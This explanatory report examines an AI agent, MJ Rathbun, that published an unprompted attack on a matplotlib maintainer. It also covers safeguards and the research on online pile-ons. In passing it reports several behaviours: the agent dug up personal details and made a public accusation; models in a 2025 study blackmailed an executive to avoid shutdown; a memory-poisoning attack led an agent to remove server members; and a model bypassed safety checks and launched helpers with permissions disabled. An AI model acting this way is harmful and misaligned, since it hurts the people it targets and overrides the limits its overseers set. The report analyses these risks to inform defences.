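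The model rejected the imaginary lawsuit almost every time, except in the one low-resource language tested (one with little text available for training). Its answers about private people varied a lot with the language and the name, but it refused in the vast majority of cases. When it did answer, it added disclaimers or wrote something that readers could not reasonably connect to a real person. These results are fairly reassuring for speakers of major languages, but a reply bot poses a harder problem because users often ask about breaking news, which the model cannot have learned about in training.

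### What current models refuse

In September 2026, Anthropic published safety results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, in its *System Card* (2026). In tests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of harmful requests without standing instructions and to 99.5% with the instructions Anthropic uses on its own chat site. In a separate test, the model controlled a computer and received 112 malicious tasks, some of which involved producing and distributing harmful content. It refused 86% of them, while the earlier Claude Opus 5 refused 94%.

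Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, of the models compared, this model refused malicious requests least often when acting as an agent. It also helped with legitimate security work most often, which suggests that usefulness comes with some willingness to do harm. Both sets of agent tests left out the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, and they cover much more than attacks on named people. Still, they give no reason to assume that newer models are steadily getting better at refusing. Models also resist less when a request looks like routine technical work. In *HarmProfile*, which used requests of that kind, all 23 models produced some harmful content in each of 15 categories, including harassment and defamation.

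These tests all measure how a model responds to a harmful request. If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, nobody made one.

The nearest laboratory precedent for an unrequested attack is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025. Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and leading models from several other developers did so in most of theirs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. MJ Rathbun likewise used what it had learned about a person who stood in its way, but it published at once instead of threatening to, and over a much smaller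 obstacle.

### Refusals and standing instructions

A refusal would have stopped the attack on Shambaugh before anyone read it, but the model would have had to refuse to carry out an idea it had generated itself. It had some reason to refuse, since it was making up a volunteer's private thoughts and had searched for personal details about him. But the post contained no threats, and the agent had instructions to blog about its work. The operator also kept switching models, so a refusal depended on which one was running that night.

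Stricter refusals would block a lot of legitimate writing. The defamation test scenarios in *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for filters that apply written policies, include a harsh restaurant review based on real visits, a disclosure of corporate misconduct, and an exposé of a local business owner based on anonymous tips. A model that refused all of these couldn't help a tenant with a negligent landlord or an employee who has found a fraud. A narrower refusal would block less of it. The model could decline to state a named person's motives as fact without evidence, but still write that Shambaugh had closed the request and that this seemed unfair. That post would have been much less damaging and would have served a fair-minded operator just as well.

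An instruction in the soul document is the easiest safeguard to add, and some evidence suggests that such reminders work. Hashemi and Macy tested Chain of Social Thought, an extra prompt step in which the model considers what harm a post might do. They took 500 Chirper agents that had posted toxic material and asked each whether it would share the same post again. Agents that received the reminder were 43% less willing than those that did not. The test measured the agents' stated willingness, not what they posted afterwards. Anthropic's results with standing instructions are firmer evidence because they come from the model's actual responses. Harmful responses fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from zero to 0.3%.

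These results give some support to the Hacker News reader who thought that one more sentence of instruction about the person on the receiving end would have prevented the attack on Shambaugh. A specific rule, such as never publishing a post about a named person without asking the operator, would probably have worked better than "Don't be an asshole". The operator would have had to answer an occasional message. But a written rule is not a guarantee, since Lynch and colleagues found that explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

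The rule is also only as secure as the file that contains it. An operator who wants an attack will leave it out, and an OpenClaw agent can delete it. Outsiders may also be able to add instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and save a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could edit the document, and later added a table of banned members and their alleged offences. Ash removed the people listed when the researcher asked it to enforce the bans.

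### Publishing limits and monitoring

Limits on publishing tools do not depend on the model's judgement. MJ Rathbun could not have published the post on its website without permission to change the site's files. The agent could still have complained in a comment on the closed pull request, where the other maintainers would have seen it and could have answered or deleted it. The operator would have lost the public blog, which was part of the experiment's purpose, but could have got the same information from private progress reports. A cap on the number of posts would not have helped, because the agent needed only one.

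Such limits have to cover every route to an audience. The suspension of Ash's Moltbook account happened to work as a publishing limit, but the accusation went out by email instead. Koebler (2026), in *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, describes an email from a self-described AI agent called Kudzu that disagreed with an article on the technology news site 404 Media. Kudzu said it had failed at its assigned task of earning money and linked to a post about that failure on Telegraph, which lets anyone publish a page without an account. Kudzu's complaint was harmless, but an agent with unrestricted web access could publish an attack the same way, even if its operator had never given it a blog. Preventing this means restricting which sites the agent can send text to, which also makes it worse at filling in forms, reporting bugs and much of the other work people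 want from it.

The company that runs the model can also monitor how people use it. Anthropic says its product safeguards include automated checks during use and later investigation. In the matplotlib case, monitoring might have detected a command labelled "Research the target" followed by a long post about that person's insecurity. It would also have had to distinguish this from a journalist's work, which can look much the same. The operator used several providers, and each might have seen only part of this activity. No provider would have been monitoring a model that ran on the operator's own computer. A later investigation would have come too late to stop publication, leaving the platforms to deal with the post.

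Monitoring affects every customer, including the great majority who attack nobody. A system strict enough to block posts like MJ Rathbun's would have to examine people's private drafts, and it would sometimes be wrong. Anthropic already blocks some cybersecurity requests automatically and accepts that some of those will be harmless. Wrongly blocking a complaint about a powerful person would be harder to defend.

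### Asking a human first

Requiring a human to read and approve any post about a named person before it goes public is the safeguard best suited to the matplotlib case, because it would not have depended on the model detecting a problem with the post. It also fits how agents often behave by default. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely used their timers to act independently and tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to be autonomous, though faulty scheduling software may explain some of this. MJ Rathbun's operator had to tell the agent to stop asking.

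It is less certain that the operator would have stopped the post. Someone who answers reports with "respond how you want" might well have approved a 1,100-word post without reading it. Even then, a record would show who had approved the attack, which would settle the main dispute about the case.

The burden of an approval rule depends on how widely it applies. Almost every comment on GitHub addresses someone by name, so a rule covering all public text would interrupt a coding agent constantly, and an operator facing dozens of requests a day would soon approve them without looking. A rule limited to new pages and posts about a named person would have required approval for the attack on Shambaugh but not for the agent's bug fixes. An agent that covers local politics would need approval for nearly everything it wrote, which seems reasonable given the harm a mistake could do to a housing clerk.

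Approval also has to come from the right person. In the Haman Harasha test, the supposed owner gave the order, so asking that person to confirm it in the same chat would not have helped. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. The company's internal monitoring also found rare cases, fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it monitored, in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks or started helper agents with permission checks switched off. The model was trying to finish its task, not pursuing an aim of its own, but an agent trying to publish a blog post could do the same. An operator can avoid much of this risk by withholding the website's password from the agent and letting it write only drafts.

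## How a public accusation turns into a pile-on

A public accusation becomes a pile-on only if other people act on it. Research on why they do comes almost entirely from cases of humans accusing other humans, mostly on Twitter (now X). In 2021 Alice Marwick, a communication researcher at the University of North Carolina, proposed a model of what she calls morally motivated networked harassment. She argues that people who join a pile-on often believe they are in the right because they see themselves as punishing someone who broke a rule.

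### The steps in Marwick's model

In Marwick's model, a pile-on starts when a member of an online community accuses someone of breaking one of its moral norms. The accusation may rest on a single incident or on a collection of old posts and screenshots ("receipts" in internet slang). The offence can look trivial to outsiders. One of Marwick's interviewees had criticised the pre-Raphaelite painters, and another had banned someone from a popular forum.

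The accusation gives readers a justification for attacking the accused. Few people would defend sending abuse to a stranger they merely dislike, but punishing a cheat or a bigot can feel like a duty. Nicole, a writer who campaigns against diet culture, had long received insults about her weight. The abuse got much worse after she asked readers to fund her work and the request was written about on a blog for people who despise fat people. Members of a related forum tried to calculate her working hours and coffee spending, hoping to show that she hadn't earned the money. She received hundreds of messages a day, still full of insults about her body, but the senders could now say they were exposing a fraud.

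Marwick found that people often construct such justifications after the harassment has begun. When the critic Anita Sarkeesian launched a feminist web series, her attackers first accused her of promoting censorship. Later they circulated fake interviews, pictures and posts that made her look dishonest and violent. A false accusation can therefore attract further falsehoods from people who had no part in the original.

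Next, an amplifier takes the accusation to a larger audience. Hardly anyone noticed a tweet by Adrienne, another interviewee, about gender diversity in young adult novels until an account with about 50,000 followers called it racist. Amplifiers often send no abuse themselves, which makes it hard to say how responsible they are. In *There's No Justice Like Angry Mob Justice*, a commentary on Marwick's work, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann points out that they often need only describe someone's conduct as a moral transgression and leave the rest unsaid. Some amplifiers are popular partly because they keep supplying their followers with new targets.

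Marwick calls the people who respond the "networked audience". They follow the same account or belong to the same community, share its values, and can see one another's reactions. Each sends a separate message, which also shows the others that the sender takes the norm seriously. Moral content seems to matter a great deal. Grimmelmann contrasts these episodes with the argument over the colour of a dress in a photograph, which spread just as widely but stayed mostly civil because nobody's values were at stake.

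The harassment often has little to do with the alleged offence. Attackers look for what Marwick calls an attack vector, a term from computer security. It is usually a characteristic such as the target's gender, race or religion. Many of the women she interviewed received rape threats and sexual insults whatever they had supposedly done wrong. Attackers seldom used men's gender against them, except in some harassment from the left. Heath, who had links to law enforcement, received messages calling him "nothing but a white man who's oppressing". Finally, the target often withdraws from public discussion, which enforces the norm of the attackers' community and shows onlookers what can happen to people who break it.

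### Elise and the restaurant

Marwick's main example is Elise, an Asian American musician in her twenties. In spring 2019, people in her Twitter network were criticising a white-owned Chinese restaurant that advertised its food as a "clean" alternative to the usual kind. Elise added a thread about racist stereotypes and the history of Chinese American cooking. After accounts with tens or hundreds of thousands of followers shared it, she began to worry about the restaurant's owner. The new readers didn't know her or the background, and she thought they were "ready to attack anything" those accounts shared.

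Elise then became a target herself. Over several days she received hundreds of angry tweets, comments on her blogs and videos, and threatening emails. Most of the tweets called her the racist. One accused her of trying to ruin people who were "literally just trying to earn a living". Her critics treated the same thread as evidence of a different offence, prejudice against white people, which their own community cared about.

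The case fits the model well, but one step is missing from the evidence because Elise never learned who had sent these people to her. She inferred that a conservative account had done it, because most of her attackers' profiles identified them as American conservatives. That is a reasonable guess, but targets can usually see only the messages that reach them, not the post that prompted them.

### The evidence behind the model

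Marwick interviewed 28 people who said they had experienced online harassment and 9 people who worked on safety teams at social media companies. She also tried to recruit people who had harassed others, been accused of it, or merely taken part in online conflicts, but none came forward. She suggests that they may have been unwilling to admit to harassment or may not have seen their actions as harassment.

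This is a serious gap, because the model's central claim is about the motives of people Marwick could not interview. Her interviews with safety staff partly fill it, since they often talk to harassers in their work. She also asked later interviewees, including all the safety staff, what they thought of the model, and revised it in response. That probably made the model more accurate, but it isn't an independent test. She also leaves open whether some pile-ons have no moral motive. Evidence that the individual steps work as she describes has to come from other research.

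### Whether moral language spreads further

If moral outrage drives pile-ons, accusations in moral language should spread further than neutral ones. Brady, Wills and colleagues tested this in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), using tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that appear in both a dictionary of moral terms and a dictionary of emotional ones, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". Each additional such word was associated with about 20% more retweets, an effect they called moral contagion.

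Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the finding in the original data, then tested it on six other collections of tweets. In their main analysis, moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six, on COVID-19 and on the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The COVID-19 result disappeared once they controlled for factors such as the author's number of followers. They also tested a deliberately absurd rival theory, that the letters X, Y and Z make tweets spread. The number of those letters in a tweet predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and it predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words in five of the six.

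Burton and colleagues use the correlation between the letter X and retweets to argue that large collections of social media data are full of accidental correlations, so a statistically significant result in one of them proves little. A few very popular tweets can also determine the result for a whole collection, and researchers have no agreed rule for when to exclude them.

Two members of the original team and new co-authors later repeated the analysis on 849,266 messages, following a plan they had registered in advance. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports a 15% increase in sharing per word. It also combines 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million observations. The average increase across those studies was 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 19%.

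The correlation is therefore probably real on average, though smaller than the first estimate and unreliable for any particular topic. A larger sample does not settle whether the words cause the sharing. The effect is also modest. If it compounds with each word, as assumed in the statistical model, a post with five extra moral-emotional words would get about 76% more shares. That makes little difference to a post with hardly any readers, whereas one link from an account like the one that found Adrienne could bring it to thousands of people.

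A research note from Oxford, *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025), suggests a much larger effect. The researchers used a language model instead of word lists to identify moral content in nine collections of tweets from the two earlier studies. Moral content predicted significantly more sharing in seven of the nine. In the COVID-19 tweets, it was associated with 3.35 times as many retweets, compared with 1.15 times when they used a word list.

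These larger figures need some caution. They describe moral content in general, after controlling for moral-emotional language, so they test a related claim, not the original one. The language model also agreed with human judges on whether a tweet was moral 72% of the time, only slightly more than the dictionaries' 68% to 70%, which hardly explains why the estimated effect tripled. The work is unfinished, and it is better evidence that the result depends on the method than that the true effect is very large.

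### Reward, danger and the share count

People can benefit from expressing outrage. Brady and others reported in 2021 that it attracts likes and shares, and other researchers have found that it signals the speaker's virtue. Both findings fit Marwick's view that people join in partly to show where they belong. Puryear, Vandello and Gray (2024), in *Moral Panics on Social Media Are Fueled by Signals of Virality*, accept this but argue that people also express outrage out of fear. In their account, a high share count makes a threatening post look more dangerous, and people respond with outrage to fight that danger.

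Three of the eight studies used 237,230 tweets and replies about climate change, immigration and COVID-19. A program trained on 26,000 labelled tweets classified whether each reply expressed moral outrage. Replies to widely shared tweets were more likely to express outrage, even after the researchers controlled for the tweet's language, its own level of outrage and its author's following. For each one-unit increase in the logarithm of retweets, the odds that a reply expressed outrage rose by 5% for climate change, 1% for immigration and 7% for COVID-19. If the logarithms are natural, an increase from one retweet to 10,000 would raise the odds by a little over half for climate change.

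In the other five studies, which were experiments with 1,499 participants in total, the researchers varied the share counts on otherwise identical posts. For one experiment, they invented a cruel trend called "dizzydogging", in which owners make their dogs dizzy for a video. Some of the 396 participants saw a post about it with one retweet, and others saw the same post with 4,367. On a seven-point scale, the higher count raised the average sense of danger from 2.17 to 2.67 and the average intention to express outrage from 2.27 to 2.87. Most people in both groups were fairly unlikely to reply, but a pile-on can form even if only a small share of a large audience does.

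The last experiment makes the theory harder to apply to pile-ons. In it, 493 people saw a post encouraging students to inhale petrol fumes. A high share count made them more inclined to condemn the situation in general, but not to make the kind of personal attacks that a pile-on consists of, such as telling the author "You seriously disgust me". Puryear and colleagues suggest that participants felt sorry for an author who seemed to be a teenager. They didn't test this explanation, but it may be right, and an adult accused of prejudice would probably get less sympathy.

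The other difficulty is that most of the experiments varied the popularity of the offensive post itself. When someone publishes an accusation, the post that spreads usually comes from the accuser, and readers may agree with them. One experiment, with 319 participants, came closer to this by including posts from political allies warning about a problem. A high share count made the problem seem more dangerous but did not significantly increase people's intention to express outrage about it. The researchers think a popular warning may also reassure readers that others are already dealing with the problem. These posts mostly concerned broad issues such as police violence, so an accusation that names one person might provoke a stronger response.

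### Whether the target seems to deserve it

Readers who are angry at someone still have to decide that abuse is acceptable. *When Online Harassment Is Perceived as Justified* (Blackwell, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on that decision. In the first, 160 people read a tweet in which a woman called Amy insulted a woman called Sarah and told her to kill herself. One group learned nothing else, a second learned that Sarah had stolen $100 from an elderly couple, and a third learned that she had stolen $10,000. Everyone then rated on seven-point scales how deserved, justified and appropriate Amy's tweet was.

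Knowing about the theft made participants rate the abuse as much more deserved (by 1.6 points for the smaller sum and 1.9 for the larger) and more justified (by 1.1 and 1.2 points), but not significantly more appropriate. Participants could apparently believe both that nobody should send such a message and that Sarah deserved it. One wrote that telling people to kill themselves was obviously wrong, then asked "who steals $10,000 from an elderly couple?"

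The amount stolen varied a hundredfold but made no significant difference. The researchers had expected people to want punishment in proportion to the offence. They suggest that stealing from the elderly may seem equally bad at any price, so other offences might give a different result. If the finding holds more widely, an accuser doesn't need to allege anything very serious. The researchers also told the participants that Sarah was guilty, so the participants had no reason to doubt it and were in the same position as readers who believe a false accusation.

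In the second experiment, 432 people learned that Sarah had stolen $1,000. Some saw only Amy's tweet, some also saw five replies supporting it, and some saw those five replies plus a sixth that objected. The supportive replies alone had no significant effect, which counts against the idea that people simply adopt the opinion of the crowd. Participants who saw the objection rated the abuse as 0.7 points less deserved and 0.5 points less justified than those who saw only Amy's tweet.

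This is encouraging, because posting one dissenting reply takes little effort. The effects were fairly small, though, and the researchers report significant differences only from the group that saw no replies, not from the group that saw only supportive replies. The second comparison would better test what an objection adds to a hostile thread. Seeing the objection did not make participants more likely to say they would criticise Amy themselves. Most said they would do nothing, and several were afraid of becoming targets if they intervened.

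### Many messages and one attack

*When Does it Become Harassment?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) helps to fill the gap that Marwick left by reporting interviews with people on both sides. The interviews, held in Korean with 32 Twitter users, were about "calling out", or publicly criticising someone for a perceived offence. Fifteen took part mainly as callers, ten as targets and seven as bystanders. Many had played more than one role, and most of the callers had also been targets. People who call others out are not necessarily harassers, but a few of these callers admitted to harassment or deliberate intimidation.

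Callers usually came across a target because people they followed were already complaining or because the platform recommended the dispute. "Someone has to be criticizing it already for it to reach me," one said. They often shared the target's tweet with a comment of their own, which let them address their followers instead of the target. One caller, who wanted to express a view on the topic, called the target "more of a scapegoat". No caller reported ever changing a target's mind.

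Earlier disputes also influenced callers, who often reacted to a tweet because they were tired of seeing others like it. One person could therefore receive anger that many strangers had provoked. Kim and colleagues treat this background as the first stage of a calling out, before the accusation. This adds to Marwick's model by helping to explain why a fairly minor remark can draw a furious response.

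Callers judged each comment separately, so someone who had written one civil criticism did not feel responsible for the threats that others sent. Targets experienced all the comments as a single attack. One woke to a notification count that had stopped at "99+" and was too frightened to open her messages. Another said it is impossible to tell how many messages are friendly when there are too many to read. One target concluded that "all attention was bad attention", since even people who defended a target could make things worse by drawing attention to the dispute.

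A person who writes one fair criticism does nothing wrong on their own, but someone who receives a thousand of them can't reply to each on its merits. Kim and colleagues propose that criticism becomes harassment when the target can no longer respond to it. This standard is more useful for pile-ons than definitions based on intent because it doesn't require anyone to have meant harm. It also makes it difficult to blame any one participant, and rules applied to one message at a time will miss the problem.

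Onlookers sometimes consider how many people have already responded. The psychologists Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin found that outrage which seems fair from one person looks more like bullying when many others express it too. Some of the Korean callers acted in line with this, including one who checked how many people had already commented and stayed out of disputes with thousands of critical posts. High share counts still increase outrage, because readers draw different conclusions from shares and replies. Wide sharing suggests that an offensive post is influencing people, while a long list of angry replies shows that its author has already received plenty of punishment. The five supportive replies in Blackwell and colleagues' experiment may have been too few to have that effect.

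People tend to feel this kind of sympathy late, since the target must already have received a great many messages. They must also be able to see those messages, and people who write by email or private message cannot see how many others have done the same.

### What happens to targets

Targets in both sets of interviews often reacted first with fear. The Korean users described panic even when the criticism was fairly mild, because they did not yet know what they had said wrong or how far it would spread. As the messages multiplied, some felt unable to do anything. Elise was depressed for a week and needed about another week before she felt comfortable leaving the house and checking her email. In the worst cases Kim and colleagues recorded, targets threatened or committed self-harm or suicide.

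Many of Marwick's interviewees were embarrassed about how badly they had taken the harassment. They told her they knew the messages came from strangers and shouldn't matter, then described anxiety and isolation. Some had nobody to talk to. One Korean target's friends did not know she had a Twitter account, so she could not explain to them what was happening.

Nothing the targets tried worked reliably. One apologised, and people then criticised her for leaving the original tweet up, though she had seen someone else accused of running away for deleting theirs. Another said nothing and woke up to hundreds of notifications. Replying early sometimes helped, but once a dispute had grown, a reply usually gave people something new to criticise. Leaving the platform did not always end the harassment. After a transgender woman tweeted about using the women's toilets, someone copied the tweet to her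 school's community website, and she began to fear that people there would find out she was transgender.

Many targets said less in public afterwards. Elise became more cautious about discussing racism, sexism and politics, and Nicole mostly stopped writing publicly and worked on her books instead. Several of the Korean users moved their opinions to private accounts. Marwick's model predicts this withdrawal, which can happen even when the accusation is false, because the target is trying to avoid another attack rather than conceding the point. The interviews can't show how common it is, because both teams recruited people through public appeals, which probably attracted those with the worst experiences.

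### MJ Rathbun's post and the model

MJ Rathbun's post supplied almost all of the first two steps of Marwick's model. It accused Scott Shambaugh of breaking a norm that its likely readers held, and it gave them a reason to be angry by presenting his decision as prejudice. The agent also compiled evidence against him from his past work. In several of Marwick's cases, a crowd gathered such evidence over time, but the agent had it ready before anyone else read the accusation.

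The agent made only a limited attempt at the next step, posting a link on the closed pull request, where the other maintainers would see it. This would reach far fewer people than a popular account recommending the post to its followers, so the agent depended on somebody else sharing the link to reach a large audience.

The agent could not supply a networked audience either, though it wrote as if it had one. It asked what "we" should do about gatekeepers, as if it were a member of the open-source community addressing other members. But members of that community also care about volunteers' time, which poor AI-written contributions had been taking up at matplotlib. If accumulated irritation influences whom people turn on, as the Korean interviews suggest, readers were likely to direct some of it at the agent. Elise's case shows how readers with different values can turn an accusation against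 the person who made it.

The agent left any harassment to its readers, whose reactions were mixed. If Shambaugh was right that the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code, the agent was aiming at something like the final step. He did not withdraw, and he wrote about the attack under his own name for a large audience, which few targets of a pile-on can do. A maintainer with no following, facing several hundred messages rather than one blog post, might well have merged the code or given up the project.

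## Stochastic harassment and the arithmetic of large audiences

The idea behind stochastic harassment is that it's easier to estimate the chance that someone in an audience will send a threat than to predict who will. ("Stochastic" means "involving chance.") Nobody could have predicted, for example, which of MJ Rathbun's readers, if any, would threaten Scott Shambaugh. The idea comes from writing about terrorism, and some of that field's disputes apply to it too.

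### From terrorism to harassment

The phrase "stochastic terrorism" goes back to 2002, when the risk analyst Gordon Woo used it in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* for a model of how often major attacks succeed. Woo wanted to help insurers price the risk. Analysts can estimate the yearly chance of a given loss from earthquakes in California without being able to predict the next big one, and Woo thought the same was possible for terrorism. The model did not address the influence of speech, though Woo remarked that public exhortations on radio, television and the internet might move scattered individuals to act.

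A pseudonymous blogger, G2geek, gave the phrase "stochastic terrorism" its current meaning in 2011: using mass communications to stir up lone attackers whose violence is "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". *Stochastic Terrorism* (G2geek, 2014) defended the definition with an invented example. An al-Qaeda spokesman emails 1,000 followers a link to a video that urges each viewer to kill one person. Three hundred watch it, and 30 killings follow within a month, by people who have never been in contact. In a second version of the example, the video is on YouTube, where 300,000 people watch it, and the order to kill is replaced with a vaguer duty to destroy infidels, so that the spokesman can deny having meant murder.

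One viewer in ten kills in the first version of the scenario, and one in 10,000 in the second. G2geek thought the larger audience made no substantial difference except to make the investigation harder. But among 300,000 people, one or two might well have committed a murder that month anyway, so having watched the video is much weaker evidence of why any one of them killed.

G2geek's main real example was Byron Williams, who wounded two police officers in 2010 on his way to commit mass murder at two organisations in San Francisco. The Fox News host Glenn Beck had attacked one of the organisations, the Tides Foundation, 29 times in the previous 18 months, and Williams named Beck as a source of his beliefs. *Stochastic terrorism* (Angove, 2024) explains that the "stochastic terrorist" in such a case is the speaker rather than the gunman.

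The meaning then widened. Popula's *four notes on stochastic terrorism* (2019) describes a shift from mass media towards the "public demonization of a person or group". Dictionary.com used the same words in *What Is “Stochastic Terrorism,” And Why Is It Trending?*, after searches for the term rose 63,389% following a mass shooting in El Paso in August 2019. Some writers now apply the term where no particular speaker stands out. Angove gives the example of the 2022 Buffalo shooting, whose perpetrator cited nobody comparable to Beck but believed a conspiracy theory that American television had often aired.

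Meanwhile, researchers were describing something similar in online abuse. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), an interview study of harassed researchers, uses the term *organic performative harassment* for pile-ons in which a prominent person calls someone out and followers attack the target, partly to win the prominent person's approval. The prominent person often sends no abuse. *The Reality of How Harassment Spreads on Twitter*, by the ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, uses "stochastic harassment" for much the same thing, defining it as "weaponizing talking points that incite others to harassment without being a harasser".

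The ADL's main example dates from December 2022, when three members of Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, a volunteer advisory group, resigned in a public letter. Mike Cernovich, a right-wing activist, replied that they should be jailed and linked to a story about child pornography on the site. The former television journalist Lara Logan accused them of complicity in failures to stop such material, and Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, agreed with her. A flood of harassment and threats followed, although neither Cernovich nor Logan had threatened anyone.

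New America treats the same episode as a case of "indirect swarming", in which an amplifier covertly signals to followers, perhaps with a phrase such as "You know what to do!", and harassment rises exponentially and then drops sharply. At the peak, the women who had resigned received 4,000 notifications every 20 minutes, more than three a second. That figure includes retweets and replies of every kind, so it measures the volume of attention rather than abuse. *The Anatomy of Indirect Swarming and Its Potential Threat to Democracies* (Abdul Rahman, 2024) uses two cases that began with resignations announced on X to distinguish indirect from direct swarming. It also proposes a statistical marker for swarms that could be used without decoding the amplifier's signal. New America describes the marker as a comparison of engagement with the number of posts at a given moment.

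### Odds and intent

These definitions usually combine two claims. The first is that a statement raises the chance that someone in the audience will act. The second is about motive, that the speaker wants this to happen and chooses words that make it deniable. "Weaponizing" and covert signalling both imply a motive.

Writers disagree about how much intent the concept requires. In 2014 G2geek added the words "deliberate or reckless" to the definition, arguing that Beck had already had a warning in 2009, the year before Williams's attack, when another fan, Richard Poplawski, killed three Pittsburgh police officers. *Stochastic Terrorism and the Authoritarian Mindset* (2024) also allows for speakers who are merely naive about the violence their words may cause. Angove worries that dropping intent altogether would make the label far too broad.

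Only the claim about odds applies easily to an agent, because it requires just a statement and an audience. It is unclear what would count as an agent wanting its readers to send threats, and an agent with no such aim has nothing to deny. Even if MJ Rathbun meant to pressure Shambaugh, that doesn't show it was counting on a crowd. An operator, however, can have a motive, or can be reckless in G2geek's sense by leaving an agent running after one of its posts has led to threats.

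New America recommends focusing less on the harasser's intent and more on what happens to the target. That approach works well for agents, but the definition of indirect swarming doesn't, because it requires a covert signal. The invented attack on the housing clerk, for example, would count only if the account that shared the agent's post was covertly signalling to its followers.

### The chance of at least one threat

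A simple calculation shows why audience size matters so much. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones for an accusation by an agent. Suppose that V people read the accusation and that each has the same small chance, q, of sending the target a threat, regardless of what the others do. The chance that a particular reader sends nothing is 1 − q, and the chance that all V readers send nothing is (1 − q)^V. The chance of at least one threat is therefore:

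1 − (1 − q)^V

If q, the chance that a given reader sends a threat, is 1 in 50,000 and 100,000 people read the post, the chance of at least one threat is about 86%, and the target can expect two on average. If only 500 people read the same accusation, the chance is about 1%, even though the typical reader is no different.

When readers differ, the formula still gives nearly the right answer using the audience's average chance, as long as each reader's chance is small. That average can vary enormously between audiences. If the 500 readers belong to a hostile forum where one member in 100 would send a threat, the chance of at least one threat is over 99%, higher than with 100,000 ordinary readers. An accuser who looks only at the number of followers can badly misjudge the risk.

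Now suppose an agent publishes 1,000 posts accusing 1,000 different people, and each post has 500 ordinary readers. Each person's risk is still about 1%, and an operator who checked any single post might reasonably consider it safe. But the posts have 500,000 readers in total, so the expected number of threats is about ten. The chance that nobody gets one is roughly 1 in 22,000. Most of the people threatened would receive a single message, so these would not be pile-ons, and the victims would have little reason to connect their experiences. Someone would have to look at the agent's whole output to notice the problem.

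The formula gives the chance of a threat, not how much the post added to that chance. A famous politician may get threats every day whatever anyone publishes, whereas strangers normally have no reason to write to a housing clerk. Measuring a post's effect means comparing the number of threats that followed it with the number that would have arrived without it. If a post doubles the threats someone receives, half of them would have come anyway, and nothing in a particular threat may show whether the post prompted it.

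### When participants draw in others

The calculation assumes readers act independently, which is a poor description of a pile-on. Marwick's *Morally Motivated Networked Harassment as Normative Reinforcement* describes participants who see and encourage one another. Readers also respond to the same accusation, and some accusations are more provocative than others. Suppose half of all accusations provoke no threats and the other half provoke them at twice the average rate. An audience of 100,000 would still send two threats on average, but the chance of at least one would fall from 86% to 49% because the same number of threats would be concentrated on fewer people.

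Woo's model also does not treat attacks as independent, but for the opposite reason. A successful major attack leads governments to tighten security, which makes another attack less likely for a while. If an attack takes three months on average to succeed when security is lax, and each success brings a year of strict security in which no attack can succeed, the long-run rate is one every 15 months rather than four a year. In a pile-on, by contrast, early messages tend to bring more.

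In the simplest model, each participant draws in R others on average. If S people start the pile-on, they draw in S × R more, who draw in S × R², and so on. When R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the expected total is S/(1 − R). With 100 starters, an R of 0.8 produces 500 participants and an R of 0.95 produces 2,000.

| R | Expected participants from 100 starters | Standard deviation |
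|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | about 870 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | about 9,950 |

The size of a pile-on is hard to forecast partly because small differences in R have large effects when R is close to 1. If R is estimated at 0.9, give or take 0.05, the predicted size ranges from about 670 participants to 2,000. Chance matters too, and the standard deviations show that even pile-ons with an R of exactly 0.95 would often differ from the average by hundreds of people. These figures assume that the number of people each participant draws in follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. Real pile-ons probably vary more, because one participant may have 30 followers and the next 200,000.

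R also changes as a dispute develops. A popular account can push it above 1, where the formula no longer applies and the crowd grows until it runs short of new people or they lose interest. R can also fall once onlookers feel that the target has been criticised enough, which would produce the sharp drop that New America describes. Even a small reduction in R can help the target, because lowering it from 0.95 to 0.9 halves the expected crowd.

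### What studies have measured

Estimates of q are scarce because researchers usually count replies or posts and seldom know how many people read the original statement. *Will I Get Hate Speech* (2025) analyses 153,144 direct replies to tweets, of which 16.3% were abusive. Of the tweets with replies, 20% received at least one abusive reply. This is not the risk that any given tweet will draw abuse, because the dataset excludes the many tweets that nobody answered. The affected tweets averaged about 1.2 abusive replies each, so very few can have set off a pile-on.

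ISD's *Tick tock traitor*, a study of violent rhetoric against American public officials, used language models to search roughly 800,000 posts from 2021 to 2025 and flagged about 8,500 instances, or around 1%. This is a rate per post about people who are already well known, so it can't be converted into the chance that a given reader of an accusation will respond with violent rhetoric.

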